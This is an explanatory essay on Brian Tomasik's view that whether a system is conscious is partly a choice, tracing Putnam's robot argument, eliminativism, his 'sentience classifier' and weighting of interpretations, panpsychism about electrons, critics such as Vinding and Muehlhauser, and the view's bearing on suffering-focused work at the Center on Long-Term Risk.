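# Brian Tomasik and the Center on Long-Term Risk on consciousness as a matter of choice

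## What does Tomasik mean by saying that consciousness is up to us to define?

Brian Tomasik is an American researcher and essayist who writes about how to reduce suffering in people, animals and minds that nobody has built yet. He holds that once we know how an insect, a computer program or an electron works physically, no further fact settles whether it is conscious, so calling it conscious is partly a decision about which processes to care about. Philosophers of mind have long debated this question, but Tomasik takes it up for a practical reason. Most of the beings that might suffer are not human, and someone who wants to help them needs a view on which of them can suffer.

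Tomasik's website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, goes back to 2006. He says he cofounded the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on reducing suffering in the long-run future, and began work there as a researcher in 2013. The *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* dates its founding to July 2013. The institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk on 6 March 2020. By then its staff had moved to London and turned to s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far). The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) also explained the change by saying that the old name seemed "confusing and grandiose". It now lists Tomasik among its advisors and hosts one of his main essays on consciousness, but he wrote the essay in the first person, as "my version" of an approach, and nothing in it commits the organisation to his view.

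### The terms of the dispute

A being is phenomenally conscious if it has subjective experience, that is, if there is something it is like to be that being. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes the "easy" problems of consciousness, which are ordinary scientific questions, from the "hard" problem. How a brain tells red from green, or comes to report its own states, is an easy problem, even if it takes decades to solve. The hard problem is, in his words, "Why should physical processing give rise to a rich inner life at all?" Chalmers suggests that experience may be a basic ingredient of reality. This is a form of property dualism, the view that some physical things also have non-physical properties. Property dualists often appeal to the zombie, an imaginary creature that matches a human atom for atom and says all the same things but has no experience.

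Tomasik holds an opposing view that Chalmers calls type-A physicalism, on which a complete list of the physical and functional facts leaves out no fact about consciousness. One route to this view is functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes, effects and internal processing, not by what they are made of. On this definition, pain is the state that injury typically causes and that leads to avoidance and distress, so a machine could be in pain. Another route is eliminativism, which in its general form claims that some of the mental states common sense recognises do not exist. In his milder version, Tomasik proposes replacing the concept "consciousness" with more exact descriptions of what brains and other systems do.

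### Putnam's robots

Half a century before Tomasik's essays, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that in one special case the question has no answer until somebody chooses one. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) imagined a robot called Oscar that is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human. He meant that the same psychological laws, involving the same states (beliefs, preferences, sensations), give the simplest account of both Oscar and us, and not just that we behave similarly. This can be true even if Oscar's brain consists of electronic switches. When Oscar sees something red, switch 72, say, turns on and plays the part that the sensation of red plays in a person. Putnam asked whether Oscar is then having the sensation or only a "sensation" in quotation marks.

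Putnam examined the arguments on each side and found none that worked. Some opponents held that a robot only plays back behaviour, as a phonograph record plays music, so its jokes really belong to its programmer. But a robot that learns can come up with a joke its programmer never thought of. Some materialists held that a sensation is a brain process. Oscar has no brain processes, but the theory does not settle whether "the sensation of red" names only the human state or covers Oscar's state too. On the traditional view, Oscar may or may not be conscious and we can never find out, although we know from our own case what it would mean for him to be conscious.

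Putnam extended the story to argue against this traditional view. In his extension, the robots build machines of their own, which he called ROBOTS and which the robots regard as mere mechanisms. A robot philosopher wonders whether ROBOTS have sensations. It can picture itself in a ROBOT's body, finds both answers conceivable, and concludes that there is a truth about this that no robot can ever know. Putnam expected his human readers to see the mistake. The robot already has the physical and psychological description of the ROBOT, and there is no reason to believe in an extra property that the description misses. The robot believes in one only because the question is grammatical and the answers are imaginable.

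But Putnam argued that our relation to robots is the same as robots' relation to ROBOTS. So the question of whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". The decision is whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community or as machines. If we treat them as members, we can find out whether a given robot is conscious the same way we find out about one another. Until we decide, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. Putnam preferred to treat robots as members, because he thought discriminating by the hardness of a body's parts was as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

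The story will mainly persuade people who already assume that the robots have nothing beyond their switches. Someone who suspects that robots might have real sensations will suspect the same of ROBOTS, and will think the robot philosopher is right to be puzzled. Putnam did show that a system could come to believe in a further fact through language and imagination alone, which makes our own belief in one weaker evidence than it seems. He thought the concept of consciousness was well defined within the community that uses it and undefined only for outsiders, so he didn't think human consciousness was ours to decide. Tomasik thinks the concept is undefined even within that community.

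### The argument from tables

From 2007 to early 2009, Tomasik himself thought there was a gap between what brains do and what experience is like. Long conversations with his friend Carl Shulman changed his mind in the autumn of 2009. He explained his new view in *Dissolving Confusion about Consciousness*, the central essay on the subject in Essays on Reducing Suffering. He doesn't claim the view is original, and credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett and many AI researchers with similar ideas.

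Tomasik starts from the claim that there are only physical processes. When a computer runs a program of a mind, its particles move and nothing else happens. Asking whether the program also produces consciousness treats consciousness as something extra that the movement might or might not produce. People may object that they feel there is more, but Tomasik replies that the thought "experience is more than neurons firing" is itself an event in a brain. Physical causes produced that thought, stored it in memory and led the person to say it, and he argues that these causes are an instance of what we call consciousness. A neuroscientist who traced them would have explained everything that anyone ever reported about experience, leaving nothing for a non-physical ingredient to explain.

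If there is no such ingredient, the word "conscious" can only sort physical processes into groups. Tomasik compares it to "table", which names a cluster of objects that resemble one another in several respects, with no sharp boundary. A flat rock on a beach is not a table, even if people eat lunch off it. If someone insisted that it was, no measurement of the rock would refute them, because everybody already agrees about its physical properties. In Tomasik's view, "conscious" names a cluster of processes in the same way, and he even infers that everything resembles the middle of the cluster to some tiny degree. Two people could agree on every signal in an insect's nervous system and still disagree about whether to call it conscious, without either being mistaken about the insect.

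Tomasik wants to know which minds deserve ethical consideration, so he defines conscious emotion as "physical operations that I care about morally", rather than consulting a dictionary or asking which grouping scientists find most useful. Most people would say that they care about a dog's pain because the dog feels it, but on Tomasik's definition, the dog's pain counts as a conscious emotion because he cares about it. He tends to say things like "minds matter if and only if they have conscious emotions". This becomes true by definition, so it can't be a reason to care about a mind. His reasons have to come from the features of particular processes that move him.

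A friend of Tomasik's complained that it is arbitrary to care about some movements of particles and not others. Tomasik agreed, but asked why we should care about a special particle of pain either, if one existed. This is a fair point about ethics, since no fact about where suffering occurs can make anyone care about it. But it supports his view of consciousness less than he suggests, because a person can accept that caring is up to us and still think there is a fact about who is in pain.

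When Tomasik writes of insect suffering that "it's up to us", he means that we choose the standard for suffering, not what goes on inside the insect. He compares consciousness with justice. People mean different things by "justice", and they can't find out which meaning to adopt by inspecting a society. But once someone has chosen a meaning, such as equality before the courts, how far a society meets it is a matter of fact, and people can get it badly wrong. Similarly, someone might count a process in an insect as suffering if the system models its own reception of "painful" signals and does not merely receive them. Whether insects do that is an open question for biologists.

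### One view in three vocabularies

Tomasik has presented his position at different times as reductionism, eliminativism and panpsychism, which seem to conflict. Reductionists hold that consciousness is real and consists of certain computations, eliminativists want to drop the concept, and panpsychists find consciousness everywhere. Tomasik explains his position in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014, last revised 2018), where he compares consciousness to élan vital, the life force that some biologists once invoked to explain what separates living things from dead matter. Today one could say that élan vital is the set of properties that define life, that the notion is too imprecise to keep, or that even atoms have a trace of it, since they too respond to stimuli. Choosing one of these descriptions over another doesn't change what one expects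 from any experiment.

Chalmers partly agrees. He calls the difference between eliminativism and a purely functional definition of consciousness terminological, but he treats panpsychism separately because panpsychists usually mean that experience is a real ingredient of matter. Tomasik's panpsychism does not include this claim, and he describes it as a poetic way of expressing type-A physicalism. The choice of words still matters to Tomasik because it affects people's sympathies. He recommends eliminativism as "training wheels" for those who call themselves reductionists but keep sliding back into property dualism.

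Tomasik's usual version of eliminativism does not deny that consciousness exists. For humans, he suggests replacing "conscious" with something like "globally available", meaning that information reaches the systems for high-level thought, speech, memory and action. By 2015 he was leaning toward dropping the word. The essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website also describes a "more radical version" of eliminativism, with the slogan that "we're not conscious but only think we are".

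Tomasik uses a toy model to explain how someone could merely think they are conscious. Suppose the visual part of a brain sends the other parts a message describing a dog in a park, with an extra entry that labels the image as appearing unified. The parts responsible for speech and thought act on that entry, so the person sincerely reports a unified visual field, although nothing in the brain had to bring the scene together in one place. A false belief requires only a physical state that represents something incorrectly, and Tomasik sees no reason why a system without experience could not have a false belief about itself. The slogan is also less drastic than it sounds. It denies consciousness in Chalmers's sense, the kind that creates a hard problem, and the milder version denies that too.

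### Pointing inward

In discussions that Tomasik reproduces in Essays on Reducing Suffering, Adriano Mannino objected that computations are not part of what he means by pain. He has pains and attends to them, and he says this is what he means by "being in pain". Tomasik answered that we can define "electron" by pointing to one because all electrons are physically identical, but minds differ. If "pain" means exactly the state Mannino is pointing to, nobody else has ever been in pain. If it means states similar to that one, someone has to specify how similar they must be, and in which respects.

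In a stronger example, Mannino imagined calling your pain behaviour "pleasure behaviour" and vice versa. You would not conclude that the two of you were just using words differently. Tomasik said this is because both words carry ethical implications, so people who disagree about whether something is pain behaviour also disagree about how to respond to it. He agreed that without the ethics, only a trivial dispute about words would remain. This explains why you would be alarmed, but it does not obviously explain why you would also think Mannino was mistaken.

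The electron reply also has a gap, because pains might share a physical structure that no one has identified yet. People pointed at water for thousands of years before anyone could define it chemically, and their samples turned out to share a structure. In 2016 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposed defining consciousness through examples, with vivid emotions and dreams counted as conscious and the release of growth hormone as not. Discussing this proposal, Tomasik concedes that a physical distinction might turn out to match the everyday concept surprisingly well. He doubts that it would reach far beyond humans, just as he would not put much trust in the answer that a program trained to tell deciduous trees from evergreens gives about a dandelion.

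Magnus Vinding wrote *Consciousness Realism* (2016) partly in reply to Tomasik, a friend. Like Tomasik, he is a physicalist, but he defends consciousness realism, the view that whether someone is conscious, and what their experience is like, are facts that don't depend on what observers decide. He treats them as facts in the same way that the pressure of a gas is a fact. On this view, an onlooker's interpretation doesn't change what it is like to be tortured. Tomasik had described consciousness, in the metaphysically special sense, as a postulate that adds useless complexity. Vinding answers that consciousness is one of the things a theory has to explain, and that the same reasoning would let us discard gravity or protein folding to get an even simpler picture of the world.

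Tomasik defends his view by arguing that our certainty about being conscious is itself a product of the brain, and may be a bug. A zombie would be just as certain, so your certainty doesn't show that you aren't one. This is a strong argument against a property dualist who thinks that experience has no physical effects. It is weaker against Vinding. If agony is identical to a certain brain state, then agony does help cause the belief that one is in agony, and a zombie with that brain state but no agony could not exist. Tomasik responds to such physicalists that the identity is only a definition, and that those who mean something more by it are "closet property dualists". The disagreement is therefore about whether a physical state can be an experience as a matter of fact, without anyone choosing to call it one.

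Vinding also warns that on Tomasik's view nobody is wrong to claim that what you call suffering is really happiness, but the view leaves less room for such a claim than Vinding implies. In Tomasik's example of a fish suffocating on the deck of a boat, aversive signals spread through its brain, its fear system releases stress hormones, it considers ways to escape, and a powerful memory forms. Anyone who denies these things is wrong on the facts. On Tomasik's view, someone who accepts them all and still calls the fish happy is misusing a word and showing alarming values but has overlooked nothing in the fish, whereas Vinding would say they had overlooked its agony.

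### Blurred edges and clear cases

Tomasik is uncomfortable with his own position. In *My Confusions about the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Tomasik (2014) admits to lying awake and repeatedly asking himself what subjective experience is. Most of the essay is a dialogue between two sides of him, Intuition and Reductionism. Intuition's best objection is that belief in free will can be explained as a kind of feeling, but this doesn't help to explain feelings themselves. The two eventually reach agreement through the example of baldness. A man who loses his hairs one at a time doesn't become bald at any exact moment, yet anybody can tell a full head of hair from a bare scalp. Similarly, present-day Iceland is more of a free democracy than Stalinist Russia was, however one weighs voting against freedom of speech. Tomasik concludes that the truth is a mix of "consciousness can be anything we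 pick" and "there is a definite answer to what is conscious".

He is right to concede this much, because the existence of borderline cases does not make the clear cases a matter of choice. We may have to decide whether a man with a few strands of hair left is bald, but not whether a man with thick hair is. The second case is up to us only in the sense that English speakers could have used "bald" to mean something else, and in that sense everything is up to us. Someone can also firmly believe in experience while accepting that our concepts of it are vague. The philosopher David Papineau thinks our concept of pain is too imprecise to settle whether it applies to octopuses, but he does not think there is anything vague about how it is for the octopus.

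The clear cases of consciousness depend on us only if Tomasik's opening claim is right that there are only physical processes for the word to classify. People who reject that claim can accept everything he says about tables and still believe that agony is a fact. Even people who accept it have little to decide about a person in agony, who will count as conscious by any standard that people are likely to propose, but the choice does matter for insects and programs.

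In *Consciousness Semanticism* (2022), Jacy Reese Anthis of the Sentience Institute argues from vagueness alone that consciousness does not exist as a property. Anthis cites and thanks Tomasik but wants an argument that needs no analogies, intuitions or commitment to physicalism. The usual definitions of consciousness, such as "what it is like" to be something, are imprecise, yet questions such as whether a certain program is conscious presuppose a precise answer. Anthis stipulates that a property exists only if someone with all relevant knowledge and power could sort the vast majority of entities by it, and argues that consciousness fails this test. Anthis accepts that each of us can refer to our own experience, but denies that this yields a category. If you point at one shape on a page of shapes and call it a "baltad", a made-up word, another person cannot tell which other shapes are baltads,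 and if you have no definition in mind, there is nothing for them to find out.

Anthis accepts that wetness and brightness fail the test too, so "does not exist" comes close to meaning "is vaguer than people assume". In practice Anthis ends up near Tomasik, separating the question of what mental capacities a being has from the question of which capacities we want to count as consciousness. But baltads lack a hidden nature only because Anthis invented them that way, and research could bear on whether our own experiences have one. Anthis imagines such evidence: neuroscientists find one circuit that all adult humans share unless they are in a vegetative state, and when it is switched off, people report that everything is the same except that it no longer feels like anything to be them. An AI reports experience if, and only if, engineers give it the same circuit. Anthis considers these findings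 extremely unlikely and maintains that semanticism would still be correct, but grants that it would then not matter much in practice.

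## How would one decide which physical systems are conscious, and how much they matter?

Tomasik gives his most detailed answer in *How to Interpret a Physical System as a Mind*, an essay on his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering. He sketches a "sentience classifier", a procedure that takes a description of a physical system and returns the emotions one attributes to it, with a number for how good or bad they are. The system could be a pilot's brain over one minute, an aphid or a web browser running on a particular computer. For your brain at a joyful moment, the output might be "joy", "elation" and +100. Tomasik thinks we all already have a rough classifier in our heads, and he wants a more explicit one so that we can examine and perhaps correct it.

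One can build a classifier from general principles, from examples, or from both. Someone has to make up scores for the examples. Tomasik imagines giving -50 to a minute of drowning and -400 to a minute of burning alive, based on people's reports, the trade-offs they make and his own intuition. He might later revise a score, for example if the finished classifier, because of certain brain activity, rated drowning as far worse than he had assumed.

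### What counts as a match

The classifier also needs a rule for deciding which other systems resemble the examples. The rule could be based on physical parts. For instance, it could equate pain with the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, so that a system is in pain if and only if it has firing C-fibres. Tomasik is a functionalist, so he would rather compare what systems do. An exact match requires the same algorithm as in the example, while a fuzzy match requires only similar kinds of operation, such as memory, planning and avoidance. He also uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between chauvinist functionalism, which accepts only certain inputs and outputs, such as nerve signals and limb movements, and liberal functionalism, which accepts any. If one person's body were the only example, these choices would have the following results.

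| | Exact match | Fuzzy match |
|---|---|---|
| **Chauvinist** | That person, and perhaps some cyborg versions of them | Many animals |
| **Liberal** | Also full digital copies of the person and, weakly, any chance process that happens to map onto their algorithm | People, animals, computer programs and perhaps crude physical processes |

Tomasik leans towards fuzzy, liberal functionalism, the most inclusive of the four. One still has to choose how much detail to compare. If a system must match a person down to the behaviour of individual molecules, only biological neurons would count as conscious, but if only outward behaviour must match, a giant table of stored answers would count too.

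### Reading a program into a gas

A functionalist has to know what a system is computing, and Tomasik argues that physics alone does not settle this. He imagines a very small Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Five numbers describe it completely: the contents of three squares of tape, the machine's internal state and the position of its reading head. Someone could record the positions of five drifting gas molecules at three different moments, stipulate that molecule 3's position at the first moment means "the third square contains 0", and assign meanings to all the other positions in the same way. Under this key, the gas has run the program, although the match comes entirely from how the key was written.

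The problem also arises for real machines. Suppose a device receives 0001 and 0001 and produces 0010. In ordinary binary notation, it has computed 1 + 1 = 2. If we read the digits from right to left, it has turned 8 and 8 into 4, and if we swap the meanings of 0 and 1, it has turned 14 and 14 into 13. In a passage that Jessica Taylor quotes, Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute argues against functionalism on the ground that "we have no principled way to choose" between such mappings.

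*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a similar argument using a logic gate. If a gate's output voltage is high only when both inputs are high, it computes AND when "high" means 1, and OR when "high" means 0. The paper concludes that computation alone cannot ground consciousness, because what a system computes depends on an observer. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that this confuses labels with causes. A voltage has the same effect on the next transistor whether we call it 1 or 0. They argue that if consciousness is computational, it must depend on how a system's parts affect one another, which an observer can test by intervening but cannot change by relabelling.

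This is a good reply to the gas example, and it suggests that Tomasik goes too far when he calls computations "fictional". But Ma and Kanai do not say which causal structures matter for experience. Their criteria could narrow down what a system is computing without determining how much each computation matters.

Tomasik thinks contrived readings are harmless. Any large enough block of matter contains the shape of a table if one mentally carves away the rest, but nobody infers that being a table has nothing to do with structure. We reserve the word for things that are natural to see as tables. Similarly, a model of a dog's brain in which the thirst signals are firing lets us predict that the dog will look for its water bowl, but reading the same signals into the molecules of a wall doesn't help us predict where those molecules will go next.

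### Weighing the interpretations

Instead of choosing one interpretation, Tomasik proposes counting all of them and giving the plausible ones more weight:

value of p = Σᵢ V(c(p, i)) × w(p, i, c(p, i))

Here p is the physical system, i is an interpretation, and c(p, i) is the computation that p performs under that interpretation. V is the moral value of a computation, and w is the weight of the interpretation. The weights of all a system's interpretations add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average.

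One way to set the weights is by simplicity. Let K be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that translates a full physical description of the system into a description of the computation. Tomasik suggests making the weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves it. The program for the gas must list every position separately, which makes K large and the weight tiny.

Suppose a system has only two interpretations. One has K = 10 and yields a computation with a value of -100, something like suffering. The other has K = 13 and yields a mildly pleasant computation with a value of +40. The first is three bits shorter, so it gets 2³ = 8 times the weight of the second, which makes the weights 8/9 and 1/9. The value of the system is 8/9 × (-100) + 1/9 × 40, or about -84.4.

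In this example, engineers could measure the system's physical states and test how it responds to changes, but they couldn't measure the -100 and the +40, which express how much somebody cares about the two computations. Weighting by simplicity is also a choice, and K is less objective than it looks because it depends on the language in which one writes the program. If another language shortened the second program by six bits and left the first unchanged, the weights would swap and the value would become about +24.4, so a system that was suffering on balance would now be happy on balance. Changing the language matters much less when the programs differ in length by thousands of bits, as they might for a standard reading of a computer and a contrived reading of a wall.

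A system's behaviour can also narrow the possible interpretations of it. Tomasik describes a learning program that receives the rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111 after an action and keeps repeating it. After it receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, it starts to avoid the action. It is simpler to assume a common way of coding negative numbers, in which they begin with a 1, than to read all six numbers as positive. The rewards would then be 3, 6 and 7, followed by -1, -5 and -8, which fits what the program did.

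### Trouble with the weights

Weighting interpretations by simplicity has a drawback, because the simplest interpretations tend to yield the simplest computations. For example, any physical process implements a machine that only moves from one state to another, if we call everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second. A rock's weights add up to 1, just as a brain's do, so a rock can matter less than a brain only if we place little value on the computations we find in it. Tomasik considers valuing these simple computations so little that they never dominate, but also considers accepting that they do dominate, because they occur everywhere in physics.

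Reliability is another possible criterion. In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states) under some mapping. Chalmers objected that Putnam's mappings fit only the events that actually occurred, whereas in a real implementation one state would still lead to the next if the surroundings had been slightly different. This counts against the gas, but the machine that changes state at noon easily meets the criterion.

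Chalmers also wants implementations to be counterfactually robust, meaning that the system would have followed the program's other branches if it had received other inputs. In Tomasik's example, a program has Santa Claus come to New York if London is windy, and the Earth circle the sun if London is calm. The world matches the program on a calm day but would not on a windy one, so the interpretation that the world is running this program deserves little weight. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Putnam had an answer to this requirement too. If we may define a physical state as any list of unrelated conditions joined by "or", we can also map the full set of counterfactuals. Blocking this move requires penalising contrived states, which brings back the problem of measuring simplicity.

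Tomasik has a different worry, which he shares with the computer scientist Mark Bishop. Suppose a large program is conscious when it runs on a certain input. We replace its variables with the values they take on that input and delete every branch that never runs. The shorter program goes through almost the same steps, but it can no longer respond to other inputs. If robustness is essential to consciousness, we have made the program less conscious by deleting code that never ran. Someone who thinks consciousness is a further fact has to say whether the experience really faded, whereas Tomasik only has to decide how much he cares about what a system would have done on other inputs. He says cases like this make him glad to be an eliminativist.

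He also tries treating the weights as probabilities, as if a computation c, under an interpretation i, had generated the physical system p. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of c and i given p is proportional to P(p | c, i) × P(c, i). The first factor is higher for detailed computations that predict the system accurately, and the second is higher for simple ones, so their product might be highest for something in between. But scientists judge physical theories by the same standard, so with enough data, the best account of what a brain is computing may be the laws of physics, from which a functionalist learns nothing about thirst or fear.

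Caspar Oesterheld's *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) applies a similar method to preferences, and Tomasik says that early drafts may have partly inspired his own proposals. Oesterheld works with cellular automata, artificial worlds whose cells change by fixed rules. For each utility function u, which assigns a number to every possible history of the world, he asks how likely an approximately rational agent with that goal would be to choose a given structure. Combining this with the prior plausibility of u gives P(u | structure), and the structure's welfare is the sum of P(u | structure) × u(history) over all utility functions. The formula gives an exact result only once someone has chosen the priors, which Oesterheld calls "ultimately subjective". He also warns that although the sum looks like an estimate of the structure's true utility, no such quantity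 exists, only the structure itself.

### Why nothing scores zero

In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014), Tomasik attributes at least a trace of consciousness to every physical system. He holds that "conscious" names a cluster, and that everything fits the concept to some degree because everything lies at a finite distance from the cluster's centre. He also sees no sharp break in physics between brains and simpler systems, and concludes that how much we value systems should have no sharp break either, although it can fall very steeply. For example, he cares much more about insects than about plants or bacteria.

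Luke Muehlhauser questioned this view while investigating, for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which beings deserve moral concern. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), he and Tomasik agreed on physicalism and functionalism, and both expected consciousness to have no sharp boundary. But Muehlhauser thought that a system needs certain features, interacting in the right way, to have any consciousness at all. He said that a fan of contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to feel even a slight affinity for sea slugs, even though sea slugs are only a finite distance from such buildings in the space of concepts. He suggested that Tomasik's panpsychism was an uninformative special case of "pan-everythingism about everything". Tomasik later accepted the description and added that his approach also implies "pansufferingism" and "panbeautyism".

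Tomasik granted that we ignore such remote resemblances in conversation, but argued that they matter to an agent that maximises something. An agent that wants as many tables as possible has to decide how much of a table an electron is. If an electron counts as a table to any degree above zero, enough electrons are worth more to the agent than one ordinary table. Similarly, the roughly 10⁸⁰ electrons in the universe might together affect a practical moral decision, even though a single electron never would.

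This shows why very small values matter to someone who adds them up, but not that the values must be above zero. A function can fall smoothly to zero at some distance from the centre and stay there, so a lack of sharp breaks in nature is compatible with Muehlhauser's view. Tomasik also sets a thing's degree of consciousness by how much moral concern he feels for it, so he cannot use its distance from a concept to decide how much concern to feel. In the end he relies on sympathy, and he reports feeling a little empathy for a water droplet once he sees that it, like him, is a collection of molecules that respond to their surroundings.

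According to the notes of their conversation, Tomasik might still agree with Muehlhauser about most cases if his concern fell steeply enough as systems became simpler and he rounded the smallest values down to zero. The harder disagreements concern creatures of intermediate complexity. Tomasik suggested comparing insects with humans by their number of neurons, or by the square root of that number. A bee has about a million neurons and a human about 86 billion, so a bee would count for about 1/86,000 of a human by the first measure and about 1/290 by the second. Muehlhauser wanted to know what the neurons do before deciding whether he cared about insects at all. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) tentatively concluded that fishes are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be, though he called his probabilities "made-up".

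### Adding up the electrons

If a person counts as 1, the combined weight of 10⁸⁰ electrons depends entirely on the weight of one.

| Weight of one electron | Combined weight |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁷⁶ people |
| 10⁻⁷⁰ | 10¹⁰ people, roughly the human population |
| 10⁻⁹⁰ | One ten-billionth of a person |
| 0 | Nothing |

The notes of the 2016 conversation use about 0.01% to illustrate how well "conscious" fits an electron. If moral weight were proportional to fit, that figure would correspond to the first row. Tomasik had no numerical estimate of the weight itself. Nobody's intuitions are fine enough to tell a weight of 10⁻⁷⁰ from one of 10⁻⁹⁰, yet electrons would together matter about as much as humanity at the first weight and hardly at all at the second.

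In *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?*, Tomasik adds that giving physics a very small weight may only postpone the problem. He assumes, generously, that intelligent computation lasts for 10²⁰⁰ years. On some cosmological theories, empty space keeps fluctuating for a number of years whose exponent alone has about 10⁵⁶ digits. Physics would then outweigh everything that minds ever experience unless its weight were practically zero. He notes, however, that some physicists doubt that such fluctuations occur in an empty universe.

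The table also doesn't show whether electrons are suffering. Tomasik compares two protons that repel each other to a hand that jerks away from a hot stove, because in both cases a condition triggers a withdrawal. But particles also attract each other, and he isn't sure that repulsion is morally different from attraction. He thinks a typical person who accepted the idea would be about as likely to find more happiness than suffering in physics as the reverse.

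Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, argues that we already have evidence against suffering in such simple systems. Some people have genetic conditions that seem to leave them unable to feel pain or suffer. Their brains are full of electrons and basic biological processes, so these do not seem to be enough for suffering. The processes these people have access to consist of particles too, even if other parts of their brains might be suffering without their knowledge. In animals, suffering seems to depend on specific genes and complex neural structures. Vinding compares suffering to wanting to attend a Taylor Swift concert in order to post about it on Instagram. We don't seriously wonder whether electrons want that, because we know how much machinery the desire requires. He thinks suffering also requires more machinery than we tend to assume.

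Tomasik attributes one kind of consciousness to a whole brain and other kinds to its parts, so on his view a person's report of feeling fine is not evidence about their electrons. Painless brains are strong evidence against the view that suffering is a basic ingredient of matter and should show up in whatever matter composes, but he doesn't hold that view. Vinding's point about complexity affects him more. If the centre of the concept "suffering" is an intricate neural process, an electron is very far from it, which is a reason to make moral weight fall faster with distance from that centre.

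Vinding also warns against considering only one speculative possibility. Campaigning on behalf of electrons might increase suffering by distracting people from worse problems or by making those who work to reduce suffering look absurd.

Tomasik's own reason for not letting the largest number decide automatically is that he regards panpsychism as a moral attitude rather than a hypothesis that could be true or false, and different moral attitudes have no common unit of value. Suppose you are undecided between valuing an electron at 10⁻⁶⁰ of a person and valuing it at nothing. If you fix the value of a person at 1 and average the two views, the universe's electrons are worth 5 × 10¹⁹ people, far more than humanity. If you instead fix the value of an electron at 1, a person is worth 10⁶⁰ on the first view and infinitely much on the second, so on average people matter more than all the electrons.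 Neither view determines which value to fix.

In practice Tomasik compromises. He told Muehlhauser that he found it unappealing to let physics dominate his priorities, and that part of him would like to limit his concern to animals such as complex vertebrates. So he borrows the idea of a moral parliament from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, which gives each moral view a share of influence and resolves conflicts between views by bargaining. As a plausible split of his resources, he suggests 10% for the clear suffering of higher animals, 25% for insects and similar creatures, 40% for digital minds in the far future and 25% for the most speculative questions, including physics. Under this split, electrons would get at most 25% of his resources, even if he raised their weight a trillionfold. He sets the shares by judgment rather than by a formula, as he does the value of a minute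 of drowning.

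## How has the view shaped work on suffering and s-risks at the Center on Long-Term Risk?

Tomasik's view of consciousness has influenced his own priorities more than those of the organisation he cofounded. It leads him to take seriously the possible suffering of insects, simple learning programs and the inner parts of larger AI systems. Most of the organisation's case for working on s-risks doesn't depend on his view, and at least one researcher there doubted it.

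### Caring about a mechanism

Tomasik's remark about the pain particle partly answers the worry that we have no reason to prevent pain if it is only particles moving. Even if such a particle existed, it would still be up to us whether to care about it. He also thinks we can care about the mechanism directly. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he reports that his list of what happens inside the suffocating fish moves him almost as much as picturing the fish in agony.

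Tomasik suggests that his view is the more cautious one. People who agree with Descartes that animals are machines without feelings can watch a dog struggle during vivisection and conclude that nothing bad is happening. An eliminativist knows that the dog's brain is full of aversive processing, so he thinks they must count the vivisection as at least somewhat bad. But this follows only if they give such processing some negative weight, which eliminativism doesn't require.

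Tomasik was already committed to reducing suffering when he adopted the view, and he admits that it might affect other people differently. He cites evidence from Anthony Jack and colleagues that people have trouble reasoning socially and physically at the same time. He particularly worries that people who view minds purely as physical objects will start to value the brains that seem most intricate or interesting. The brain of a person under torture looks distinctive, with intense activity and lasting changes, but he thinks we have to imagine being that person to appreciate how awful it is. He therefore recommends the physical outlook as an exercise to combine with ordinary empathy. This is a large concession from someone who wants to replace the concept of consciousness, because it implies that the more exact descriptions are a poor guide to what matters on their own.

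In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Keith Frankish (2024) defends a closely related view against the same worry. Illusionists deny that experiences have private qualities that no functional description could capture. Like Tomasik, they think the brain misleads us into believing in these qualities. Galen Strawson objects that if this were true, nobody would ever have suffered. Frankish replies that Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures, and that illusionists can likewise accept that pain is real. He thinks its badness lies in how it grabs our attention, disrupts our thoughts and makes us desperate for relief.

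François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, had posed a harder problem. He imagined Piotr, who wakes every night in the worst pain imaginable, cannot move for an hour, and remembers nothing in the morning. Piotr's zombie twin goes through the same functional states without any experience. Most people feel Piotr's hour is worse than the twin's. But illusionists think all of us are like the twin, so perhaps they should conclude our pain is less bad than we thought.

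Frankish answers that we imagine the two cases differently. For Piotr, we recall our own worst pain, while for the twin, we roughly imagine some desires and judgments. If illusionism is true, the pain we recalled was itself a functional state, and fully imagining the twin's state would mean imagining the same thing. Frankish also reverses the example by taking away Piotr's distress, racing heart, wish for relief and even his belief that he is in pain, leaving only the private quality. He doubts that this would be worse than having all the reactions without the quality. His reply won't persuade anyone who is sure that the private quality exists, but it shows that illusionists can consistently care about pain as much as everyone else.

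Kammerer (2024) argues more radically, in *Sentientism still under threat*, that phenomenal consciousness is probably not especially important morally: a conscious state matters no more than the most similar nonconscious state. Pain can still matter on this view. Kammerer compares the position he rejects to sexism, because men have rights, but being male does not give them special rights that women lack.

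One of Kammerer's arguments assumes that human consciousness consists of information broadcast widely across the brain, which always involves a certain kind of activity in the frontal cortex. Our concept of consciousness would then refer equally well to the broadcasting and to the neural activity. An AI could broadcast information without the neural activity, so whether to call it conscious would be "a semantic decision". Our intuitions conflict too. Many people doubt that a nation of people imitating neurons would be conscious, which favours identifying consciousness with the neural activity. But many also think they would stay conscious if silicon parts gradually replaced their neurons, which favours identifying it with the broadcasting. He concludes that consciousness is too indeterminate to have the moral role people give it.

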